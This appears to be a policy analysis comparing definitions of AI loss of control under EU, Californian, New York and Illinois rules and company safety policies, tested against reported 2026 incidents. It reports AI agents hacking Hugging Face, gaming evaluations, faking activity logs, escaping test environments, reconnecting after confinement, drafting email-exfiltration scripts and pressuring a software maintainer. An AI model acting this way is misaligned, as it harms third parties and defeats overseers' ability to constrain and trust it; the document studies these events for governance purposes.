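Under the European code's wording, the attack counts as loss of control if losing one of the code's three abilities is enough, but not if a company must lose all three. OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, which went to great lengths to get around instructions to use only the specified flaw. It could still shut them down, except for one version that it overlooked for a few days. The attack counts more clearly under the UN panel's wording, which depends on whether people can reliably "constrain" a system, because OpenAI's constraints failed both before and after the repair of early July.

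The definition in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* excludes the attack on any of the three readings of "no clear path to regaining control", because a path existed, OpenAI could afford it, and its staff knew how to end a test run. This holds even for 12 July, when Hugging Face didn't know who the attacker was and OpenAI didn't know there was an attack, because Hugging Face could protect its own systems without that knowledge and did so a day later. The 2026 wording, "extremely costly or impossible", also excludes the attack unless the unpublished costs turn out to be enormous.

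On Stix and colleagues' thresholds, the attack is probably a deviation, the same category as case A, the deleted database. The label fits badly because a deviation is supposed to be easy to contain, whereas containing this attack occupied the whole company, and finding the last running version took ten days. But containing it was not difficult in the way that case B is. The July attack falls between the taxonomy's two lower degrees, and the taxonomy has no category for it.

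IST's warning scale covers more of what happened, since the attack had several features of its Level 4. The agents acquired credentials without permission and tried to get a passing score by methods that OpenAI had forbidden. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, agents also faked parts of their own activity records. This concealment was small in scale, though, and the agents' reasoning shows that it was meant to fool an automated scorer, not people.

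### What the people involved called it

OpenAI (2026) first announced a "security incident during model evaluation", and Hugging Face also called it a "security incident". By late August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was also describing the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. AND Magazine's *Part 2* quotes the company as calling the episode a "warning shot". The technical report never uses the phrase "loss of control". It calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. Wijk and colleagues refer to a "hacking incident" and, when discussing how companies should investigate such events, to "misalignment incidents".

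These names lead investigators to ask different questions. People who investigate a security incident ask how the intruder got in, and people who investigate misalignment ask why the model tried to. Neither question is about whether anyone could have stopped it. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the established categories of safety and security incidents. It is now adding a misalignment procedure to its incident response plan, and the procedure will specify who may pause or end an activity.

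The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to agents that escaped, broke into Hugging Face and then came back. His claim concerns control over computers rather than over a model, and agents with administrator rights did hold part of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July. But OpenAI says those agents belonged to later test runs and had not come back from anywhere, and that their activity against its own systems played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

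The UN panel came closest to an official classification. In its September brief, it described the July events as a case in which the risk factors for loss of control "came together", but it did not call the events a loss of control, even though they appear to meet its own definition.

### Other incidents up to December 2026

Several other incidents came to light in the same months, most with far less detail. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, a newspaper's list of incidents, gives each a line or two. Between April and July, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and entered the systems of three real organisations. In May, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies by guessing passwords and using exposed credentials. In June, an OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for statistics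 on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

The misconfigurations affect whether these incidents count as loss of control, because an agent that uses access people left open by mistake may not have disobeyed anyone. In that case, nobody has failed to direct it in the European code's sense. Whether the Claude and Gemini models disobeyed depends on their instructions about real targets, which the list doesn't include.

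The UK AI Security Institute has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues cite the report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. According to a summary by The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the main AI companies, so the named cases are probably a small and unrepresentative sample.

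In October, the company Trajectory Labs asked AI agents for the official answers to mathematics problems it knew did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation whose benchmark supposedly contained the problems. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy, along with a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours it logged 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution, found the real server and reconnected. This account comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of reporting by BleepingComputer. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm that.

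The experiment is hard to classify under any definition that rests on disobedience, because the agents obeyed the instruction to keep going but broke limits that the researchers imposed later. The researchers largely caused the agents' persistence, but their failed attempt to confine the agents still counts as a failure to constrain them.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, the agent never ran them, which makes the incident a near miss. The outages that hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November do not belong among these incidents. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* traces them to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, although the US Homeland Security Secretary repeated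 a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible.

| Event | European code | 2025 wording | 2026 wording | Stix and colleagues' thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI, July) | Yes, if losing one ability is enough | No | Almost certainly not; cost unknown | Probably a deviation; cost unknown |
| Three organisations (Anthropic, April–July) | Unknown; depends on the instructions | Probably not; recovery unknown | Probably not; cost unknown | Probably a deviation; cost unknown |
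| Three companies (Gemini, May) | Unknown; depends on the instructions | Probably not; recovery unknown | Probably not; cost unknown | Probably a deviation; cost unknown |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI, June) | Unknown; depends on the instructions | Probably not; recovery unknown | Probably not; cost unknown | Probably a deviation; cost unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
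| Epoch AI's website (October) | Yes, if losing one ability is enough | Probably not | Probably not; cost unknown | Probably a deviation; cost unknown |
| Unused email scripts (OpenAI, disclosed in November) | Arguably | No | No | Deviation at most |

Of the four definitions in the table, only the European code's clearly includes any of these events, and only on its broader reading. None of the events is similar enough to case B to test whether a definition covers cases where recovery is possible but ruinous.

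### Statements that predate the attack

In November 2025, Stix and colleagues concluded that no real event had yet reached the level of loss of control. That probably remains true after the July attack, which is unlikely to have passed the damage threshold on which their conclusion depends. But their real examples were a deleted database and an unwanted purchase, whereas in July hundreds of agents attacked another company together. Giving all three events the same label therefore provides little indication of how far AI systems have moved towards the threshold.

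In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues stated that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. The attack does not refute this, since recovery was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone knows, extremely costly. But the statement was about the systems of that time and is a less reliable guide to newer ones. By July, agents could find previously unknown security flaws, divide work among hundreds of copies and regain access after a repair. Those abilities would make recovery much harder if the model were running somewhere its developer could not reach. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one company head's forecast, but the event he describes would be case B on a larger scale.

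A third statement shows how much such claims depend on disclosure. On 23 June 2026, *Signals in the Noise* reported that nobody had confirmed a real-world loss-of-control incident. By then, OpenAI's agents had been accessing the internet without permission for four weeks. Some OpenAI staff had seen this, but no outsider could have known.

The most systematic assessment of the evidence, published in October 2026, doesn't cover the attack. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2025 and assessed 19 of them, which tested models released up to the middle of that year. They looked for eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside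 the laboratory. They classed a study as speculative if it failed on any of these criteria, regardless of its findings.

They conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Six of the eight properties received the same grade. The evidence was slightly against models having situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The evidence on autonomous replication was speculative because the only two studies reached opposite conclusions. No study scored well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

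The July attack is relevant to that weakness because it took place on working systems that belonged to real companies. It is strong evidence that agents will game a test even when this harms other people. But it is evidence against agents trying to preserve themselves, since Wijk and colleagues found that some agents agreed to experiments likely to ruin their own runs for the benefit of the group. However strong the earlier studies are, the attack appears to meet Uuk and colleagues' definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could not reliably predict or steer its agents.

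It is less certain how far the July attack generalises. OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, an unusually persistent model and messages from other agents. In its own preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software setup of its public products. Research models run without those protections, so this finding offers little reassurance about them. The attack also provides no new evidence about autonomous replication, the property that would do most to make recovery from a similar event ruinous.

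## What the choice changes in laws and company policies

Whether an event counts as loss of control has legal consequences only where a rule attaches a duty to the term. Current rules mainly require AI developers to assess and reduce risks in advance and to report incidents afterward. A definition that works for one of these duties may work poorly for the other.

### The European code of practice

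The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a company complies with the act if it follows the code of practice. In that code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

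The code's definition of loss of control has no recovery condition, but recovery does appear in a separate list of features that help signatories identify systemic risks. Three of the features are essential: the risk must be specific to the most capable models, have an impact on the European market, and be able to spread at scale. Six others contribute but are not essential, including being "difficult or impossible to reverse". A risk has this feature if it would cause permanent changes, or lasting ones that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to put right.

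The drafters therefore grouped very costly recovery with impossible recovery, as Bengio and colleagues later did in their 2026 definition, but the drafters required neither. The feature is also more about repair than control, so an event could have it even if engineers switched the system off within an hour.

The code's rule on weighing harm does more to limit its broad definition. Where the list of risks is unclear, signatories must interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm. This supports Stix and colleagues' doubt that the drafters meant to include a single deleted database. But a model that could force governments to shut down networks for weeks poses a systemic risk, even if everyone expects the shutdown to work.

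Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. They set their own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and if a model fails them, they must add safeguards and assess it again. They must also confirm their safety framework, the document that describes this process, at least two weeks before release.

The wording of the duty to report serious incidents, by contrast, doesn't include the term "loss of control". The reporting deadline depends on the kind of harm the model contributed to, directly or indirectly.

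| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model's removal of its own weights from secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company updates its report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to deal with the related risks. An incident could therefore count as resolved while copies of the model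 were still running beyond anyone's reach, since anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can run a copy. Near misses don't require their own report, but companies must include patterns of near misses when they report a connected incident.

Recovery matters only in the first row, where the meaning of "irreversible" is uncertain. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's commentary, describes draft guidance from the Commission under which a disruption is irreversible if restoration is not reliably possible without long lead times, for example because physical infrastructure or specialised equipment must be rebuilt. Some disruptions would therefore count as irreversible even though slow, expensive recovery is possible. But the European Commission (2025) wrote that draft for a separate reporting duty, which covers high-risk AI systems under a different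 article of the act. The draft is good evidence of how European officials understand the word, but it doesn't bind anyone who interprets the code.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenues above $500 million. The act, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", including loss of control, which it does not define.

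| Critical safety incident | Condition about harm |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Apparently the catastrophic-risk threshold |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

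A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading "the control of its frontier developer or user". Because this last condition refers only to control by the developer or user, a model that escapes from its developer meets it even if a government could easily stop the model.

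Since the act doesn't define loss of control, a court might have to decide whether control must be hard to regain. Suppose a robot running on one of these models ignores a command and breaks a worker's arm, and a colleague then switches the robot off. The developer would have to report the accident under a wide definition, but not under one that requires the loss to be permanent. The wide definition fits the act better. If the loss had to be permanent, the loss-of-control category would add little to the catastrophic one, because few permanent losses would be too small to count as catastrophes. The legislature also explained that reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", which suggests events that someone can still influence.

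Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will begin publishing anonymised summaries in 2027. Until then, outsiders can do little to check how companies interpret "loss of control", which the law does not define.

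Even before any incident, the larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will circumvent oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Both duties cover events from which people could recover, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes such events.

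New York and Illinois have copied these definitions almost word for word. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the current version in March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

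An earlier version of the New York law would have been much more useful for detecting loss of control. According to the National Law Review, the 2025 text required developers to disclose critical failures of technical or administrative controls. The failure had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but it didn't have to injure anyone. The 2026 amendment replaced that text with California's injury condition, so developers now generally have to disclose a dangerous control failure only if it injures someone or involves a model deceiving its developer.

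The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses the 72-hour deadline. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In December 2026, California's reporting duty is therefore the only one of the three in force.

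### A bill that covers ordinary disobedience

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines the term far more broadly. Its "loss-of-control scenario" is any one of seven kinds of behaviour, including acting contrary to instructions, deviating from operators' rules, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting shutdown mechanisms. Only the seventh, unpredictable behaviour, has to be harmful. The definition has no condition about recovery, so a chatbot that answers in French after its operator has told it to use English would qualify.

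The bill contains no duty to report loss-of-control scenarios. Requiring a report of every one would be absurd under so broad a definition. Instead, the bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models to estimate how likely they are to cause "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios and attempts at them. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Testers have good reason to record small deviations, since a model that breaks minor rules in a laboratory may break important ones elsewhere. But the department would need to report small and large deviations separately, because a single figure for the likelihood of a loss-of-control scenario would be close to 100% for almost any model.

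The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no action since the bill's referral to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte separately proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) for federal oversight of advanced AI.

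| Rule | Is loss of control defined? | Does recovery matter? | First report due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European code | Yes | Only for disruption of infrastructure | 2 to 15 days | In use, voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | In force from January 2027 |
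| Illinois, SB 315 | No | No | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | In force from January 2027, partly from 2028 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, very broadly | No | No duty to report | Not enacted |

### The four cases under the European and Californian rules

The European code and SB 53 differ most on events that are expensive but injure nobody. The table assumes that the AI system in each case is advanced enough for both rules to cover it. In reality, the small program in case C would probably fall outside both, even if it were impossible to remove.

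| Case | European code | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A: deleted database | Within 15 days, if the loss is serious harm to property | No report |
| B: self-copying agent | Within 5 days, as a cybersecurity breach | Uncertain if nobody is injured |
| C: harmless program | Within 5 days, if it took its own weights and the breach counts as serious | No report, unless it deceived its developer |
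| D: takeover | Within 2 days, if it disrupts infrastructure irreversibly | Required if it injures anyone or crosses the catastrophic threshold |

If nobody is hurt during the network shutdowns of case B, the event doesn't meet California's condition for loss of control. It might still count as harm from a catastrophic risk, since the agent evaded its developer's control, but only if damage to or loss of property exceeds $1 billion. The total cost is far above that, but most of it is lost trade and working time. California's definition of property includes intangible property, which might cover corrupted data, but a shop that cannot take payments for three weeks has lost sales rather than property. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a fall in the value of company shares doesn't count either. New York's act has the same exclusion.

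The developer could also argue that the governments, not the model, caused the damage. That argument is weaker, because the governments ordered the shutdown in response to the model's escape, and the act requires only that the model materially contribute to the harm. Still, a developer could plausibly conclude that it didn't have to report an extremely expensive loss of control under either category. If even one person were injured because an emergency call failed, the developer would have to report the event, since the act sets no minimum severity for bodily injury.

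How hard it is to regain control makes no comparable difference. In an earlier example, an AI system at a chemical plant released a toxic cloud that killed thousands of people, and an operator switched the system off at once. California law would require the developer to report that accident because of the deaths. The developer would not have to report an agent that resisted removal for a year without injuring anyone or damaging property, unless the agent had deceived the developer.

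The deception category partly fills this gap, because it concerns weakened oversight and requires no injury. However, it covers only deception of the model's developer, not of a user or another company. It also excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, and the developer must judge whether the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been injured in July's attack on Hugging Face, so only this category could easily apply, and whether it does depends largely on that judgement. Some agents faked their activity records, but apparently to fool an automated scorer. The question would be simpler under the European code, which makes a cyberattack reportable in itself. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July and would have had until 25 July to report it, if the code covers a research model that the company never meant to release.

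### Reporting an event that nobody can reverse

No existing law limits its reporting duty to unrecoverable events, but a court that defined loss of control narrowly could limit the loss-of-control category in the state laws to such events. One argument against doing so is that the duty to report them would be useless, because there might be no working authority left to receive the report. California's legislature wanted reports to help the government monitor, assess and respond, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that governments need to hear of incidents so that they can intervene before a catastrophe. A report cannot serve that purpose if every possible intervention would fail.

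The argument is convincing for extinction or a sudden takeover, but not for every unrecoverable event. In case C, people can never remove the program, but every public authority is still working. A report could help officials find out how the program escaped and prevent the same developer's next model from escaping too. Officials may also be able to reduce the harm done by a system nobody can stop, for instance by disconnecting hospitals from the networks it uses.

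A more serious difficulty is that, under a duty limited to unrecoverable events, the company would have to judge during the incident whether recovery was impossible, and it has commercial reasons to be optimistic. A lower standard of proof would help. New York's reporting deadline can start from a reasonable belief, and the European code's from a reasonable suspicion. If a narrow duty used either standard, some reports would arrive while authorities could still act. But the company would stay silent earlier, when recovery was difficult but still possible and a government could help most.

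A wide definition doesn't guarantee a timely report either. The copying agent described earlier doubles its 100 copies daily and outpaces removal after 2.85 days. If the developer notices the escape immediately but waits until the last permitted moment to report it, the number of copies will be as follows:

| Deadline | Copies at the deadline |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 200 |
| 2 days | 400 |
| 72 hours | 800 |
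| 5 days | 3,200 |
| 15 days | About 3.3 million |

Only the two shortest deadlines expire in time, and neither would normally apply to an escape that had not yet caused any harm. The European two-day deadline requires a serious disruption of infrastructure. California's 24-hour deadline covers imminent danger to life, but only from a "critical safety incident", and a loss of control becomes one only after it has caused death or injury. Unless the event qualifies in another way, such as through deception, the developer has no duty to report it until someone is hurt. The injury condition can therefore delay a report until control is no longer easy to regain, much as requiring the loss to be permanent would.

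The argument about missing authorities barely applies to duties to assess risk in advance. Regulators are in place before a model's release and can demand safeguards then, which is the only time they can help with an event that nobody could reverse. A law that required companies to assess only unrecoverable events would therefore still do some good, but it would let them ignore case B, whose enormous cost is also worth preventing.

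Such a law would also give companies less evidence about rare disasters, because people learn about them partly from smaller failures. Signatories of the European code have to consider information about serious incidents when they assess risks. The code's drafters also want companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because information about the causes of an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices the incident. Legislators could reasonably use a wide definition for reporting and apply their strictest release conditions only to models that might cause an unrecoverable event.

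### What company policies measure

AI companies' safety policies mostly resemble duties to assess risk in advance. They set thresholds and describe the safeguards the company will apply if a model crosses one during development. Companies revise these policies often, and the wording compared here dates from 2025 for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from 2026 for Meta.

Google DeepMind's policy, as Chin and colleagues summarise it, covers misaligned models that could undermine human control. A model reaches the first threshold for this risk when it can work out relevant details of its own situation and get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The threshold is based on capability, though the company chose these abilities because of how they could affect oversight. A model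 can reach it without having escaped, regardless of how hard it would be to stop if it did.

Meta's policy explicitly mentions loss of control. According to Chin and colleagues, it focuses on ways the company could become unable to understand and oversee its own systems. Its example capabilities are doing AI research autonomously, recognising a test, recognising that a monitor is present, and changing behaviour in response to particular monitors. The last three would make a company's evidence about its model unreliable, so they concern detection, which is the first step in regaining control.

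OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks and for AI self-improvement. It placed the undermining of safeguards, which is closer to loss of control, in a separate group of risks that needed more research. To qualify for a threshold, a risk had to meet five criteria, one of which was that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". This is the closest any of the four policies comes to a recovery condition, but an instantaneous harm qualifies even if people can repair it. OpenAI also uses the criterion to choose which kinds of risk to track, not to classify particular events. The company has also discussed loss of control in the reports that accompany its models, where Stix and colleagues found it included among the effects on society.

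Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy likewise set its thresholds by capability, in particular a model's ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction and to automate AI research. If a model crossed the AI research threshold, Anthropic committed to identifying the main risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. The policy covered undermined oversight in this explanation rather than in the threshold.

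None of the four companies sets its threshold at an unrecoverable outcome. This makes sense because a company that waited for one would have no chance to apply its safeguards. A capability threshold also lets a company act without first settling what loss of control means. But capability alone is a poor guide to how hard it would be to regain control. A model that can evade monitoring is fairly easy to stop if it runs only in its developer's data centre. If the developer has published the weights of an equally capable model, thousands of people may be running copies, and nobody can recall them all. Both models would cross the same threshold. The European code's list of risk sources is more complete because it includes how a company releases a model and how easily someone could steal the weights.

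The state laws also give these policies some legal force. In California, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and in New York the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The framework must address catastrophic risks as the law defines them, but the company chooses its own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose such a risk. If the company moved a threshold from undermined oversight to unrecoverable outcomes, it would have to act less often, and a regulator could enforce fewer promises.

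## How wide, narrow and graded definitions change risk estimates and preparation

Companies and legislatures write down the thresholds that regulators enforce, but people who forecast or prepare for loss of control usually have to decide for themselves what the term covers. Their decision also affects what data they will have later. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the definition of an incident determines which events people recognise as incidents, and that researchers can estimate how often future incidents will happen by extrapolating from past ones. An organisation that recorded only unrecoverable events would have almost no data to extrapolate from.

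### The case for a wide definition

A wide definition matches most of the loss-of-control scenarios that researchers describe in detail. Eight of the 12 scenarios whose costs Stix and colleagues estimated fall in their category for containable events, though a dozen scenarios by a few writers are weak evidence of what the term ought to mean. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* states more explicitly than most sources that loss of control can be "localized and reversible, or systemic and irreversible". It also requires that there be "no dependable way to regain control". Both can be true, because people may regain control by a method they could not have depended on, as governments do in case B.

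Emergency planning is a better reason to include recoverable cases. Planners who took "loss of control" to mean only the scenarios that Gruetzemacher classes as impossible to recover from would have no response to plan. Much of this planning remains to be done, because Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in companies' safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection.

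Governments can plan for some costly AI incidents under another name, such as cyberattacks or blackouts. But Somani and colleagues think firewalls, malware detection and other traditional safeguards may be insufficient against an AI system, so a plan written for ordinary cyberattacks could leave out measures that responders need.

The argument about planning also overstates how clearly the two kinds of event can be separated. Responders often won't know whether recovery is possible, so they would follow the same plan in either case. Gruetzemacher himself considers incidents in which containment delays an unrecoverable outcome without ending the AI system's attempt to take control. A response plan could therefore be useful even if the event later proved unrecoverable.

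### Small events as warnings

Supporters of a wide definition also argue that small failures give warning of large ones. Stix and colleagues accept this for some deviations. Other industries already collect information about small failures. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules treat near misses as information for managing risk. European rules on financial firms' computer systems also group related incidents that share a root cause, so several small failures can together count as a major one.

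The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has begun similar work on AI. *Signals in the Noise* describes how its Loss of Control Observatory analysed more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period. A narrow definition of loss of control would exclude nearly all of these incidents. The rise could partly reflect more people using AI agents or sharing transcripts, so incidents per conversation would be better evidence than the total.

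Small events predict large ones only if they share causes. A deleted database is evidence that a model sometimes disobeys instructions, but it reveals little about whether the model could copy itself to other machines or resist removal. An attempt to escape a test environment is more informative. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), IST notes that earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, and had given up. A record of those failed attempts, along with measurements of how quickly the models were improving, could have suggested that a later model would succeed.

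People can record a warning without acting on it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* quotes a letter to OpenAI in which American state attorneys general cite "red flags" that preceded the July attack. One was an agent that had left future versions of itself instructions on how to escape. A category for such events would have helped only if it had come with instructions on how to respond.

People may also learn the wrong lesson from a warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent system would give no warning, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker one. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might conclude that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics, and speed up development.

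*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of the race to build artificial general intelligence. In a simplified version, the winner of a race between two companies gains *V*, and with probability *q* the race ends in a disaster in which each company loses *D*. The winner expects *V* − *qD* and the loser expects −*qD*, so winning is worth *V* more than losing, whatever the value of *D*. A frightening event that convinces both companies that *D* is larger than they thought does not change that difference. It could even accelerate the race if each company believes it is safer than its rival. In the model, a warning works only if it changes the payoffs, for example by leading to rules that make companies liable for damage.

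That conclusion depends on a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. It also covers only companies competing with each other, and a government outside the race could respond to a warning by changing the rules. The essay *Warning shots* is more hopeful, arguing that many people are not paying attention to AI risk, so even a less harmful event such as the July attack can shift opinion.

### The case for a narrow definition

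A narrow definition of AI loss of control covers only events from which control can't be regained. People have made most technologies safer by trial and error, and engineers can still do this after a recoverable event by working out what went wrong and fixing it before the next one. They may not get another attempt after an unrecoverable event, so trial and error no longer works.

Uuk and colleagues give a related reason for concentrating on AI systems that seek power. Such systems acquire resources and resist interference because doing so is useful for almost any goal, and a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that just behaves unpredictably. Their paper's definition of loss of control is broad, but Uuk and colleagues choose to study the most dangerous form of what it covers.

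The risk of losing control could also give governments a reason to cooperate, even if the loss wouldn't be permanent. Stix and colleagues observe that a strict loss of control could start in one country but would affect every country, so each has an interest in making sure that the others don't cause one. The same reasoning applies to case B, where the agent's copies cross borders and governments that had no part in building it have to shut down their networks.

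Gruetzemacher suggests that, in a significant number of cases, catastrophic incidents would be substantially easier to detect and verify than milder ones. This favours a narrow focus on catastrophic incidents if the aim is to avoid misclassifying events. Such a focus is less helpful if an incident becomes obvious only after it can no longer be stopped.

Stix and colleagues worry that applying "loss of control" to lesser events would "cry wolf" and lead the public to see the real threat as remote and speculative. They don't test this, and the reaction to the July attack suggests that using the term more narrowly would not prevent scepticism. OpenAI called the attack a security incident, and Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) treated it as a serious warning. But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes people who dismissed it as a marketing stunt,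 though a few social media posts are weak evidence either way.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who argued in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible has happened yet in a warning shot, by definition, so others can always treat the same event as a minor bug. If Gwern is right, disputes about small events will continue whatever anyone calls them.

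A narrow definition also makes incident records less useful. If only a permanent takeover counts as loss of control, the number of recorded cases will stay at zero until one happens, so a long run of zeros would be poor evidence of safety.

### The case for a graded definition

*Signals in the Noise* adopts a graded definition because small and extreme failures need different detection methods and government responses. Naming each degree separately lets planners prepare for cases where control can be regained at high cost, while treating extinction as a different kind of outcome.

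The main objection is that nobody knows exactly where one degree ends and the next begins. IST's use of its own warning scale shows how much this leaves to judgement. In August, IST placed three sets of incidents at Level 2: the attack on Hugging Face, the entry of Anthropic's models into three organisations' systems, and unsanctioned behaviour during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In the third set, one agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. IST found three of its seven warning signs in that case: unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation.

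On a literal reading of the published scale, that case belongs higher, since three signs in a single case are a criterion for Level 4. IST chose Level 2 because the incidents had reached real systems and shared one sign, the unauthorised acquisition of resources. That reason supports a rating of at least Level 2 but doesn't rule out a higher one.

IST had offered a possible explanation in February, when Verma said that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people could, in theory, reverse the event. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, so that case was clearly reversible. But reversibility would only rule out Level 4, and the individual criteria for that level do not mention it. Two analysts who knew the scale well could therefore assign the same event different levels.

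An event's degree can change over time. In the earlier example of the copying agent, recovery cost about $1.2 million on day 2 and about $1.8 billion on day 4. If only the recovery cost counted, the event would cross Stix and colleagues' threshold of $1.4 billion within those two days and change from a deviation into a bounded loss of control. Such changes aren't necessarily a flaw in a graded definition. Meteorologists, for example, change a hurricane's category as its winds strengthen, and the categories are still useful. But any stated degree has to include a date, and officials also need to know whether the event is getting better or worse.

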